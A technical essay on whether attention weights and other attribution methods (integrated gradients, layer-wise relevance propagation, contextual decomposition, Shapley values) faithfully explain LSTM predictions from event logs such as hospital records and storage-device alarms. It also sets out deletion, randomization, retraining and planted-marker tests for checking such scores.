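*Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (Kumar, Cypko and Amft, 2026) applies standard attention over LSTM states to 10,000 hospital admissions. The paper states that the weights "reflect the relative importance of each time step". Its experiments measure how well the model's patient vectors separate the stages of kidney disease and predict death in intensive care, but they don't test whether the hours with large weights matter to the prediction.

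The network doesn't seem to need the attention weights to predict death. When trained directly on that task, the LSTM with attention had an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the plain LSTM. The best model for separating the disease stages was a time-aware LSTM with no weight per time step, which had an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the LSTM with attention. Kumar and colleagues call this model a T-LSTM, but it shrinks the entire memory by a learned exponential function of elapsed time, which is closer to GRU-D.

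This study and the survey by Das and colleagues both state what the attention weights mean without testing that interpretation, but two papers are too few to show what is usual in the field. Li and Padman, for instance, tested the attention weights in their 2025 model by blanking out visits.

In some of these models, the LSTM's input already mixes information from different times. Kumar and colleagues divided the first 72 hours of each admission into one-hour steps and filled gaps with the last known value. They also added the patient's age, sex and other fixed details to every step. If a blood test from hour 10 is not repeated by hour 40, its result appears again in the input for hour 40, and a large weight on that hour could reflect the old result or the patient's age. Zhang and colleagues carried vital signs forward for up to 8 hours and laboratory results for up to 24. For these models,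 even an attention weight applied directly to the input would not show when the decisive measurement was taken.

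## Do methods that trace the output back through the LSTM do better?

An attention weight or a composite score describes one point inside a network. Other attribution methods start from a trained model's output and work out how much each input contributed to it, so they also account for the LSTM and the output weights. They work without an attention layer and can be used on a model that already has event scores.

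### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

The simplest of these methods multiplies an input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$
R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).
$$

An event's score is the sum of this product over the entries of its embedding. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but they are not guaranteed to add up to the output. The method also fails on the earlier example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, because the slope is zero at $x = 2$.

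Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$
\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \lambda (x - x')\big)\, d\lambda .
$$

For the same function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, adding up the slopes along the line recovers the total change in the output, so the method satisfies completeness.

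In practice, a program adds up the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built from LSTMs. They recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large.

### Integrated gradients for composite scores

Neither Bai and colleagues nor Giurgiu and Schumann applied integrated gradients to their models, but the formula follows from their equations. Let the baseline be a history in which every window is empty, though the LSTM still performs a step for each. If one holds the composite scores fixed and scales all the window vectors up from zero together, the contribution of event $x$ in window $t$ to the logit $\ell$ is

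$$
C_t(x) = \varphi_t(x)\,\big(\bar g_t \cdot e_x\big), \qquad
\bar g_t = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t}(\lambda w_1, \dots, \lambda w_T)\, d\lambda .
$$

This contribution is the composite score multiplied by a term for how the LSTM and the output weights transform the embedding. The earlier approximation used the slope at the actual input. This one uses the average slope, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the logit and its baseline value.

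Treating the composite scores themselves as the inputs gives the same formula. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with transformer attention weights, and reports that the results reflected the importance of attention heads better than the raw weights did. It also notes that a neutral reference point is hard to find in a transformer, because the parallel heads and the connections that bypass attention usually stay active. Timeline and the storage model have no bypass, so if all the scores are zero, no event reaches the LSTM.

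Holding the scores fixed involves the same approximation as RETAIN's contribution coefficient, since deleting an event would change the attention among the others. To let attention respond, one can give each event type a presence $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its frequency and also its term in every softmax:

$$
\alpha_{nx} = \frac{m_x\, e^{s_{nx}}}{\sum_y m_y\, e^{s_{ny}}} .
$$

Here $s_{nx}$ is the relevance number of event $x$ for event $n$. An event with a presence of 0 neither pays nor receives attention. When all the presences rise together from 0 to 1, they cancel out in the softmax, so the window vectors follow the same straight line as before. But the slope with respect to a single presence now includes the shift in attention. Writing $\tilde e_n$ for the context vector of event $n$, the contribution becomes

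$$
C'_t(x) = \bar g_t \cdot \Big( \varphi_t(x)\, e_x + r_x\, \delta_x\, \tilde e_x - \sum_n r_n\, \delta_n\, \alpha_{nx}\, \tilde e_n \Big).
$$

The term with $\tilde e_x$ measures what the event adds by attending to others, and the sum after it measures what the event displaces by receiving attention. These two effects cancel over a whole window, so the total stays the same.

The table shows the results of both versions on the example in which event C had the lowest score but determined the prediction. The last column is the logit with the event minus the logit without it.

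| Event | Composite score | Contribution, scores fixed | Contribution, attention free | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 0 | +0.20 | +1.04 |
| B | 0.68 | +0.32 | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| C | 0.20 | −1.87 | −2.24 | −1.89 |
| Total | 2.00 | −1.55 | −1.55 | |

Both versions correctly identify C as the event that mattered most and show that it lowered the risk. With the scores fixed, A contributes nothing. With attention free, A's contribution has the right sign but is only a fifth of the effect of deleting A. All the events are present to the same degree at each point along the line, so the method picks up only small changes in the balance of attention, whereas deleting A changes that balance a lot.

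Both versions keep the decay terms fixed, because removing an event doesn't change its age. To measure how much an alarm's timing mattered, one could instead integrate over its elapsed time, for instance from 14 days down to its actual age. For most event types, the starting point would be close to having no event, but Timeline's heart failure code is an exception because it counts for more as it gets older.

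### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended it to LSTMs. Where a neuron adds up weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

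$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .
$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by a value close to zero. The input relevances add up to the output, except for what $\epsilon$ and the biases absorb.

LSTMs also multiply gates by signals, and a product has no obvious shares. Arras and colleagues give everything to the signal:

$$
R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}} .
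$$

The memory cell in the first section kept 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from its old content and added 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 from the new candidate. The old content receives 71 percent of the cell's relevance, and the new candidate receives 29 percent. The forget and input gates receive none.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) justifies the rule by finding the nearest point where the product is zero. The gate's sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is, and a first-order approximation around that point assigns no relevance to the gate. The result is exact only if the signal doesn't level off as $\tanh$ does. The paper also argues that the gate's value already counts, because it scales the product and therefore affects how much relevance the product receives from above.

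The rule can miss influential events in an event history. Suppose a log records that a technician replaced a drive, and the only effect of this event is to close the forget gate and erase the earlier alarms from the LSTM's memory. Without the event, those alarms would remain in memory and could change the prediction completely, yet the rule would give the event zero relevance. Gradients do pass through the gate.

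### Why old events fade

Arras and colleagues also worked out how relevance spreads over time in a simplified LSTM in which events don't affect later candidates. The relevance of what event $s$ wrote into the memory cell is

$$
R_s = \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{T} f_r\Big)\, i_s z_s\, k ,
$$

where $k$ is the same for all events. Unless the forget gates are close to 1, only the last few steps receive much relevance. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, calls the problem "vanishing saliency" and proposes a form of attention to reduce it.

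An old event's faded relevance can be accurate, because the forget gates that reduce it in the formula also shrink the event's content in the memory. A low relevance then means that little of the content is left. It is misleading if the event mattered by changing later gates, because this rule ignores that effect. In the storage model, an old alarm's relevance shrinks first through its decay term and again through the forget gates.

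Arras and colleagues propose LSTMs that are easier to trace, for example by fixing every forget gate at 1 so that each event keeps its full credit. An LSTM with this change couldn't learn to discard stale alarms, although decay terms applied before it could partly compensate.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, carry the calculation forwards. They choose a word or phrase and split the hidden state at every step into two parts,

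$$
h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t ,
$$

where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything else. The score of the phrase is $W\beta_T$, with $W$ the output weights.

To make the split, they need to write $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ as a sum of one term for each part. They average over the orders in which the parts could arrive:

$$
L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].
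$$

For $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 1$, the terms are about 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to $\tanh(3)$, or 0.995. The method treats the gates in the same way, then multiplies out the products in the cell update. Products of two quantities from the phrase go into $\beta$, while products of one from the phrase and one from another word are interactions and go into $\gamma$.

For any one phrase, the phrase's part and the rest's part add up exactly to the hidden state. But the scores of separate events needn't add up to the output, because each event's calculation assigns its interactions with other events to the rest. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes this assignment as a source of error, in addition to the error from replacing nonlinear functions with sums.

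Contextual decomposition has the advantage that it can score a group of events together. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it gives "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the four other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried score "favorite" as neutral or negative. An engineer could similarly score all of one evening's slow-write alarms together. However, a negative score for "favorite" might correctly reflect the word's effect in that sentence, so the example doesn't show which method is more faithful.

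### Shapley values for sequences

Shapley values apply the averaging of the Shapley-Shubik method, from the first section, to events. With $m$ events, the contribution of event $i$ is

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].
$$

Here $f(S)$ is the output when a neutral background value replaces every event outside $S$. The contributions add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the background alone. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it also works when the weights are secret.

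The trouble is the number of subsets, which doubles with every event. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, estimate the values from a sample of subsets and first merge old events into a single block. Starting from the recent end of the history, they try each point at which one could split it into an old part and a recent part. With two parts, there are only four subsets to run:

$$
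\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\text{none}) + f(\text{all}) - f(\text{recent})\big].
$$

Once this value falls below a chosen tolerance, everything before the split becomes one block. Suppose the storage model gave 0.03 with no alarms, 0.05 with only the first ten windows, 0.86 with only the last five and 0.87 with all of them. The first ten windows would then contribute 0.015. With a tolerance of 0.02, they would be merged, which would cut the number of subsets from 32,768 for 15 windows to 64. The risk is that large contributions within a block can cancel out and leave a small total.

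Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects bank account takeovers using gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. For cases that the network flagged, they could cut the history to 10 percent of its length, and the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score on average. An explanation that varied only the latest event would therefore miss more than half of the score. The client's age contributed heavily, and a later audit confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients. This is better evidence of faithfulness than plausibility alone, because the explanation led to a correct prediction about the network.

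### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with one memory cell each to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence. Each number's contribution should equal the number itself, except that in subtraction the second number's contribution should be its negative. The table gives correlations with the first and second number, averaged over 50 LSTMs for each task.

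| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Share of relevance on the two numbers, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| Replacing one input with zeros | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |

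Subtraction is harder because the LSTM has to store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are close to their limits, where the method's approximation is inaccurate. Replacing an input with zeros probably fails because the LSTMs were never trained on a sequence with only one marked number. So even the most direct measure of importance can be wrong when it produces an input unlike the training data.

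They also deleted up to three words from film reviews that a bidirectional LSTM had classified correctly. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting the words with the largest individual effect on the probability. LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input 66. Gradient × input may have done well in the arithmetic tasks because their answers are simple and linear. The study did not include attention or integrated gradients.

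### Comparisons with attention

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compared attention with gradient methods on the same models. For text, they used LSTMs and convolutional networks, each with two kinds of attention. They removed the word with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign indicated. On Yelp reviews, raw attention failed in 31 percent of cases, meaning that removing the word with the most attention made the model more confident in its prediction. The product of attention and its gradient failed in 2 percent. On news topics, the figures were 28 and 3 percent.

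Raw attention can't be negative, so it was bound to do badly on this test. But the gradient helped select better words even without its sign. On the Yelp reviews, multiplying attention by only the size of the gradient cut the failure rate to 15 percent. Integrated gradients were not clearly better than the product of attention and gradient, and failed in 23 percent of cases for one of the convolutional networks.

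*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison to storage failures. Its models predict how many more cycles simulated jet engines will run before failing. Setting the top-ranked fifth of the sensor readings to zero changed an LSTM's prediction by 36 cycles when the ranking came from integrated gradients, and by 35 when it came from blanking out small patches. The change was only 13 cycles when the ranking came from attention, but that result is not directly comparable because the attention weights came from a transformer and each weight covered all the sensors at one time step.

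On hospital records, Fan and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better than a random ranking in all nine combinations of model and task, including those with a recurrent model that had no attention. LIME and DeepLIFT (a method related to LRP) each did worse than the random ranking in three of the nine. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) tested models that recommend items from a user's past interactions. On its measure, where values near −1 are good, integrated gradients always scored below −0.9 on two transformers. Scores for a method that traces attention ranged from −0.94 on one transformer to +0.93 on another.

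These results are fairly strong evidence against using raw attention to rank inputs. They are weaker evidence against composite scores, because none of the studies tested attention placed before an LSTM. A composite score multiplied by the average slope would be a natural equivalent of the product that did well in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Baselines, cost and disagreement

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both depend on the baseline the input is compared with. For the failing storage device, a baseline without alarms would explain why its risk was higher than that of a silent device. A baseline with the usual routine alarms would explain why its risk was higher than that of an ordinary device, and large read transfers, which are common everywhere, would probably contribute less.

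Finding a baseline can be hard. Murdoch and colleagues needed "extended experimentation" and advice from the inventors of integrated gradients before they got reasonable values for their LSTMs. They settled on a text made up entirely of periods, and numerical problems still made about 6 percent of the Yelp results unusable. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes clinical models whose input has no code for "no event". Three of the attribution methods it adapted to this format were about as faithful as random scores. Composite-score models have an advantage here because an empty window is a vector of zeros.

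The points between the baseline and the input are also unrealistic. Halfway between them, every alarm has half its usual embedding, which never happens in a real log. Shapley values use whole events, but in combinations that may never occur, such as a discharge without an admission.

Mathematical axioms don't determine which attribution method to use. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof of this fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. LRP violates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues consider fundamental, which is that two networks that compute the same function should have the same attributions. This violation matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer than to someone who cares only about its inputs and outputs.

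Computing time depends on the number of predictions to explain. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining 137,778 predictions of death in hospital would take 300 hours with Shapley values and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36 percent faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. For a single failing device, even evaluating all 32,768 subsets of its windows would be feasible.

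A method can also give different explanations for models that predict about equally well. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their LSTM from another random start, the rank correlation between the old and new attributions was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for blanking out patches. Each explanation could be faithful to its own LSTM, but an engineer should hesitate to draw conclusions about the hardware from only one.

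### An LSTM built to be taken apart

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *DeLELSTM* (2023), changed the model instead of the explanation method. Their network runs an ordinary LSTM with hidden state $H_t$ alongside a set of small LSTMs that each read one variable. At every step, it approximates $H_t$ by a linear combination of the small hidden states:

$$
H_t \approx \sum_i \big[a_{t,i}\, h^i_{t-1} + b_{t,i}\,(h^i_t - h^i_{t-1})\big].
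$$

The number $a_{t,i}$ is the weight of variable $i$'s past, and $b_{t,i}$ is the weight of its latest change. The network computes both by least squares and uses the approximation, not $H_t$ itself, for its prediction and its next step. On air pollution data, its error was the same as an ordinary LSTM's (26.6), while RETAIN's was lower, at 24.9. On electricity consumption, it had the lowest error of the five models tested.

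DeLELSTM's importance scores use only the sizes of $a$ and $b$. They leave out the lengths and directions of the hidden states and the small network that turns the approximation into a prediction, so they share a weakness of composite scores. They also rate variables rather than single events. To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained a new LSTM on the half of the electricity variables that each model ranked highest. The error was 1.677 with DeLELSTM's choice and 1.695 with RETAIN's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This test measures whether the chosen variables are useful for prediction, not whether DeLELSTM relied on them.

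### Is attention an answer to a different question?

Bastings and Filippova seem right to prefer methods that cover the whole path from input to output when the engineer asks which alarms led to a failure probability of 0.87. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that in an LSTM with attention, an input can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, besides attention. The engineer then mainly has to choose between deleting alarms and using a gradient method with a sensible baseline.

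A defender of attention can reply that the weights have a different purpose, which is to show what one component of the model did. Suppose a developer wants to check whether the storage model ignores alarms from the first week because of its decay terms. The developer can see this directly from the decay terms. An integrated gradient near zero wouldn't show that the decay terms were the cause, because a closed forget gate, an embedding that the LSTM doesn't respond to, or two effects that cancel out could produce the same value.

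## How can a per-event score be tested on one's own model?

Anyone who can rerun a model can test its event scores by changing the log, the training data or the weights and checking whether the effect matches the scores. Most of these tests come from work on text and images, and some need adapting for event histories.

### Deleting the events with the highest scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for text classifiers that carry over directly. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full log $x$, and let $r$ be the set of events with the highest scores. Then

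$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad
\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).
$$

If the events in $r$ matter, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should hardly lower it. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. In the earlier example, the model gives a failure probability of 0.87 with all 15 windows, 0.86 with only the last five and 0.05 with only the first ten. As an explanation, the last five windows have a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.01.

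Both measures depend on how many events $r$ contains. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results. They do the same with random scores, because deleting half of a text can damage a prediction even when the words are chosen at random. The table gives this average for film reviews and for articles about clinical trials. It also shows how well each ranking matched the words that people marked as evidence, where 1 is a perfect match.

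| Ranking | Reviews: match with people | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Trials: match with people | Trials: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Attention over LSTM states matched human judgments best on both datasets. But on the trial articles, deleting the words with the most attention had no more effect than deleting random ones. That model had an F1 of only 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues note that rankings differ little when a model predicts poorly. The storage model, with an F1 of 0.24, may be hard to test for the same reason.

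Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion has the same problem as leave-one-out when events duplicate each other. Deleting events in growing groups helps, because the prediction falls once all the duplicates are gone.

### What else changes when an event disappears

Deleting a word often breaks a sentence, but deleting one alarm from a log usually leaves a log that could have occurred. One exception is a hospital record that loses a diagnosis but keeps the treatment for it. Testing sufficiency is more likely to produce an unrealistic history than testing comprehensiveness. The two highest-scoring events for the failing storage device are both in window 15, so keeping only those events leaves a history with a single window. Giurgiu and Schumann report that such histories are very rare in their data, so the LSTM was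 trained on few of them.

The composite score belongs to an event type in a window, so the natural unit to delete is all of its occurrences there, for instance all three slow-write alarms. Deleting only one of the three tests the effect of frequency instead. Deletion also changes how attention is divided among the remaining events. Setting the event's embedding to zero instead, while keeping the attention weights unchanged, measures only what the embedding contributed.

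In the storage model, deleting an event can move the window boundaries. Suppose a device logs alarms at hours 1, 6, 10 and 11, and the clustering algorithm has to form two windows. The best grouping is {1, 6} and {10, 11}, with a total squared distance of 13, compared with 14 for {1} and {6, 10, 11}. Without the alarm at hour 11, the best grouping is {1} and {6, 10}. The alarm at hour 6 now attends to a different alarm, and its decay term changes too, because all events in a window share one elapsed time.

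Deleting an event may also change the number of windows. The dynamic program takes that number as given, but the Ckmeans.1d.dp software can also choose it using the Bayesian information criterion, a feature Giurgiu and Schumann praise. It therefore makes sense to run the test twice, once with the original windows to see how the network responds to the deletion, and once after clustering the shortened log again to see how the whole system responds.

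### Checking the direction of the effect

The polarity test by Liu and colleagues, from the previous section, deletes the top-ranked input and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction that the score's sign implies:

$$
\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*), \qquad
\text{violation if } s(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0,
$$

where $x^*$ is the input with the largest score in absolute value and $s(x^*)$ is that score. Liu and colleagues ran each test with three kinds of deletion and averaged the results. They cut the input out, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a neutral token.

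The table gives the share of violations, averaged over their tasks. The middle column is for attention models that aren't transformers, including the LSTMs.

| Score | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

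On transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. Violations also became more common when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models, which is a bad sign for scores that have an LSTM between them and the output. Measures such as sufficiency didn't detect the problem, since their values were nearly the same for groups of examples with no violations and groups made up entirely of violations. This is probably because they average over many inputs, while the polarity test looks only at the highest-scoring one.

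The earlier example with events A, B and C fails this test. The model gave a failure probability of 0.18, so it predicted "healthy" with a confidence of 0.82. Event A had the highest score, but deleting it raised that confidence to 0.93.

Composite scores have no sign, so they will often fail in this way on healthy devices. If most alarms raise the risk, deleting the top alarm from a healthy device's history usually lowers the predicted risk further. An engineer should therefore count violations separately for predicted failures and predicted healthy devices. A low violation rate among predicted failures would support reading a high score as a reason for the alert.

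### A protocol for composite scores

For a model like Timeline or the storage model, a basic deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank all the events in a log by composite score.
2. Delete the top $k$ events, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and recompute the whole model each time, including the attention weights.
3. Do the same with many random orders, and with an order that goes from the newest window to the oldest and breaks ties at random.
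4. Average the resulting curves over many logs and compare them.

The comparison with recency matters most. The decay terms keep most old events out of the LSTM, so an order that starts with recent events will usually beat a random order, even if the rest of the score is meaningless.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a recent window contains events P and Q, each with a decay term of 0.9, and an older window contains R and S, each with a decay term of 0.4. Each event occurred once. In both windows, the first event gives 0.8 of its attention to itself, and the second gives 0.6 of its attention to the first. The scores are 1.26 for P, 0.54 for Q, 0.56 for R and 0.24 for S.

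Now suppose the LSTM reads only one coordinate, on which all four embeddings have the value 0.5. What it receives from a window is half the window's total score, and attention has no effect on that total. The attention weights are therefore irrelevant to the prediction. With one memory cell, gates close to 1, an output weight of 7 and a bias of −3.5, the failure probabilities are:

| Events deleted | By score (P, R, Q, S) | By recency | At random |
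|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The score order never beats the recency order, and after two deletions it does much worse because attention has put R ahead of Q. It does beat the random order after one deletion and after three, so someone who made only that comparison might conclude that the scores work.

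The two orders can also be hard to tell apart. Giurgiu and Schumann list 25 scores for the failing device, and five of the six highest belong to the six most recent entries. After six deletions, the two orders would therefore have removed the same entries except for one, and any difference between the predictions would come from that one difference. The test needs many logs, and the first few deletions will be the most informative.

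A stricter comparison randomly shuffles the scores among the events within each window. This preserves nearly all of the effect of window age on the ranking. If the original ranking does no better than the shuffled one, the way the score is divided within windows doesn't help identify which events matter. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the original and shuffled rankings would perform identically.

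### Moving an event in time

The decay term is easier to test on its own. In both models the attention weights depend only on which events share a window. If one moves a whole window to another date without changing the order of the windows, the attention weights stay the same and only the decay terms change. Any change in the prediction must then come from them. (With the storage model, one has to keep the windows fixed instead of clustering the alarms again.)

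Bai and colleagues moved a cancer diagnosis in records with one code per window. Repeating the experiment on real records would show whether the result holds when a window has eight codes. Plotting the logit next to the decay term would show whether the two fall together.

For the failing storage device, one could move window 15 back to just after window 14. One could also do the reverse and feed a window's vector to the LSTM at an earlier step without changing its decay terms. If this changes the prediction, the LSTM is itself sensitive to the order of events, and the scores leave out that effect.

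### Removing events and retraining

Even a plausible deletion can produce inputs unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant color. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

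The remove-and-retrain method removes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and the test data, trains new models and measures their accuracy. Gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking by this measure. A later critique, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the method consistently favors blurry attributions, a bias with no obvious equivalent for lists of events.

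The main limitation is that retraining produces a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only one of two equally good inputs. Without that input, the retrained model uses the other and is just as accurate, so the test wrongly rejects a correct explanation.

Hooker and colleagues defended retraining with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 inputs contained information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of the original model but not of retrained ones, so they concluded that deletion without retraining is misleading. However, all 16 inputs shared the same source of noise, so a fitted linear model would generally use the 12 to cancel the noise in the 4. Deletion therefore arguably gave the correct result for the original model, which relied on the 12, even though retraining showed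 that a new model could do without them.

*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* applies retraining to event data. Eleven people wore glasses with cameras and motion sensors while they read, wrote and used laptops and phones. The model uses ten types of head, eye and pupil events to predict whether a person switched tasks within a two-second window. The researchers ranked the event types by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights, then trained new models on some of the types.

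| Event types used for training | AUC |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.909 |
| The highest-ranked type (head still) | 0.891 |
| The three highest-ranked types (all head events) | 0.906 |
| Head still, no rapid eye movement, blink | 0.900 |
| The seven lowest-ranked types (all eye and pupil events) | 0.776 |

The head events evidently carry nearly all the information a model needs for this task. The researchers suggest this is because the people who labeled the recordings relied on visible cues, and people often move their heads when they switch tasks. The result is useful for someone deciding which sensors to build into a pair of glasses.

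It is weaker evidence about the original model, which could have relied heavily on eye events that duplicated information from the head events. The fourth row shows that this is a real possibility, since two eye events can largely replace two of the three head events. The study also has no random comparison. Ten event types give only 120 possible sets of three, so one could train a model on each set and see where the top-ranked three place. The ranking also averages over many windows, so even a perfect result wouldn't confirm the score of any single event.

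Retraining could show little for the storage model, because its balanced accuracy is 0.60, only 0.10 above the chance level of 0.50.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The paper replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new explanation with the original by rank correlation. An explanation that stays the same while the predictions become worthless can't help anyone debug the model. Two of the image methods tested, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, showed no change even with every layer randomized.

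The formula for composite scores contains no output weights or LSTM weights, so randomizing both will leave every score unchanged while the prediction turns into noise. The scores change only when one randomizes the embeddings, the query and key matrices or the decay parameters. RETAIN's contribution coefficients would change at the first step, because they include the output weights.

This means that the scores can't reveal a problem in the LSTM. It doesn't prove that a composite score is wrong about the trained model, since training adjusts all the parts together.

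Comparing the trained scores with those of an untrained model is a useful check on the remaining parts. Timeline's starting values already favor recent codes, so the two rankings may be similar, and only the difference between them reflects learning. Adebayo and colleagues also train models on shuffled labels. If a storage model trained on shuffled failure labels gives explanations that seem just as sensible, their plausibility is weak evidence that they are faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of randomizing weights depend on the task and data, so passing the test once doesn't validate a method in general.

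For integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the ranking by absolute value stayed similar under randomization, because the method multiplies by the input, while the correlation between signed values fell to about zero. Composite scores multiplied by a slope could behave the same way, so one should compare the signed values.

### Training again from another seed

Retraining the same model with different random seeds shows how much an explanation depends on chance. The wearable study trained 165 models, 15 for each of 11 splits of the data, and measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in attributions that comes from differences between the items being scored rather than from disagreement between models. It was 0.744 for a single model and 0.998 for the average of all 165. The second figure is high mostly because averaging 165 models that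 agree this well gives a stable result, so the first is the relevant one for an engineer with one deployed model.

Even high stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a score that simply measured recency would be perfectly stable.

### Planting a known cause

In all these tests, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues get around this by altering the data. They replace the labels with coin flips, so that nothing in the original inputs predicts them, and then add a marker to every input with a positive label. A model that is nearly always right on new data must be using the marker, and the attributions should fall on it. They measure

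$$
\text{share on the marker} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{marker}} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|} .
$$

This share should have been close to 100 percent for image models with a test accuracy above 95 percent. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, was the best of five methods and averaged 69 percent. The altered regions covered 40 percent of the image on average.

To test a score on storage logs, one could label the logs "fail" or "healthy" at random and insert an invented alarm into every "fail" log. The alarm should appear at random ages, because otherwise ranking events by recency would also find it. Only the "fail" logs can test the scores, because in the "healthy" logs the model relies on the alarm's absence, and a missing event has no score.

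Composite scores could fail this test because an event can raise its neighbors' scores instead of its own. A model could detect the invented alarm through its effect on neighboring events while the alarm's own score stays close to zero.

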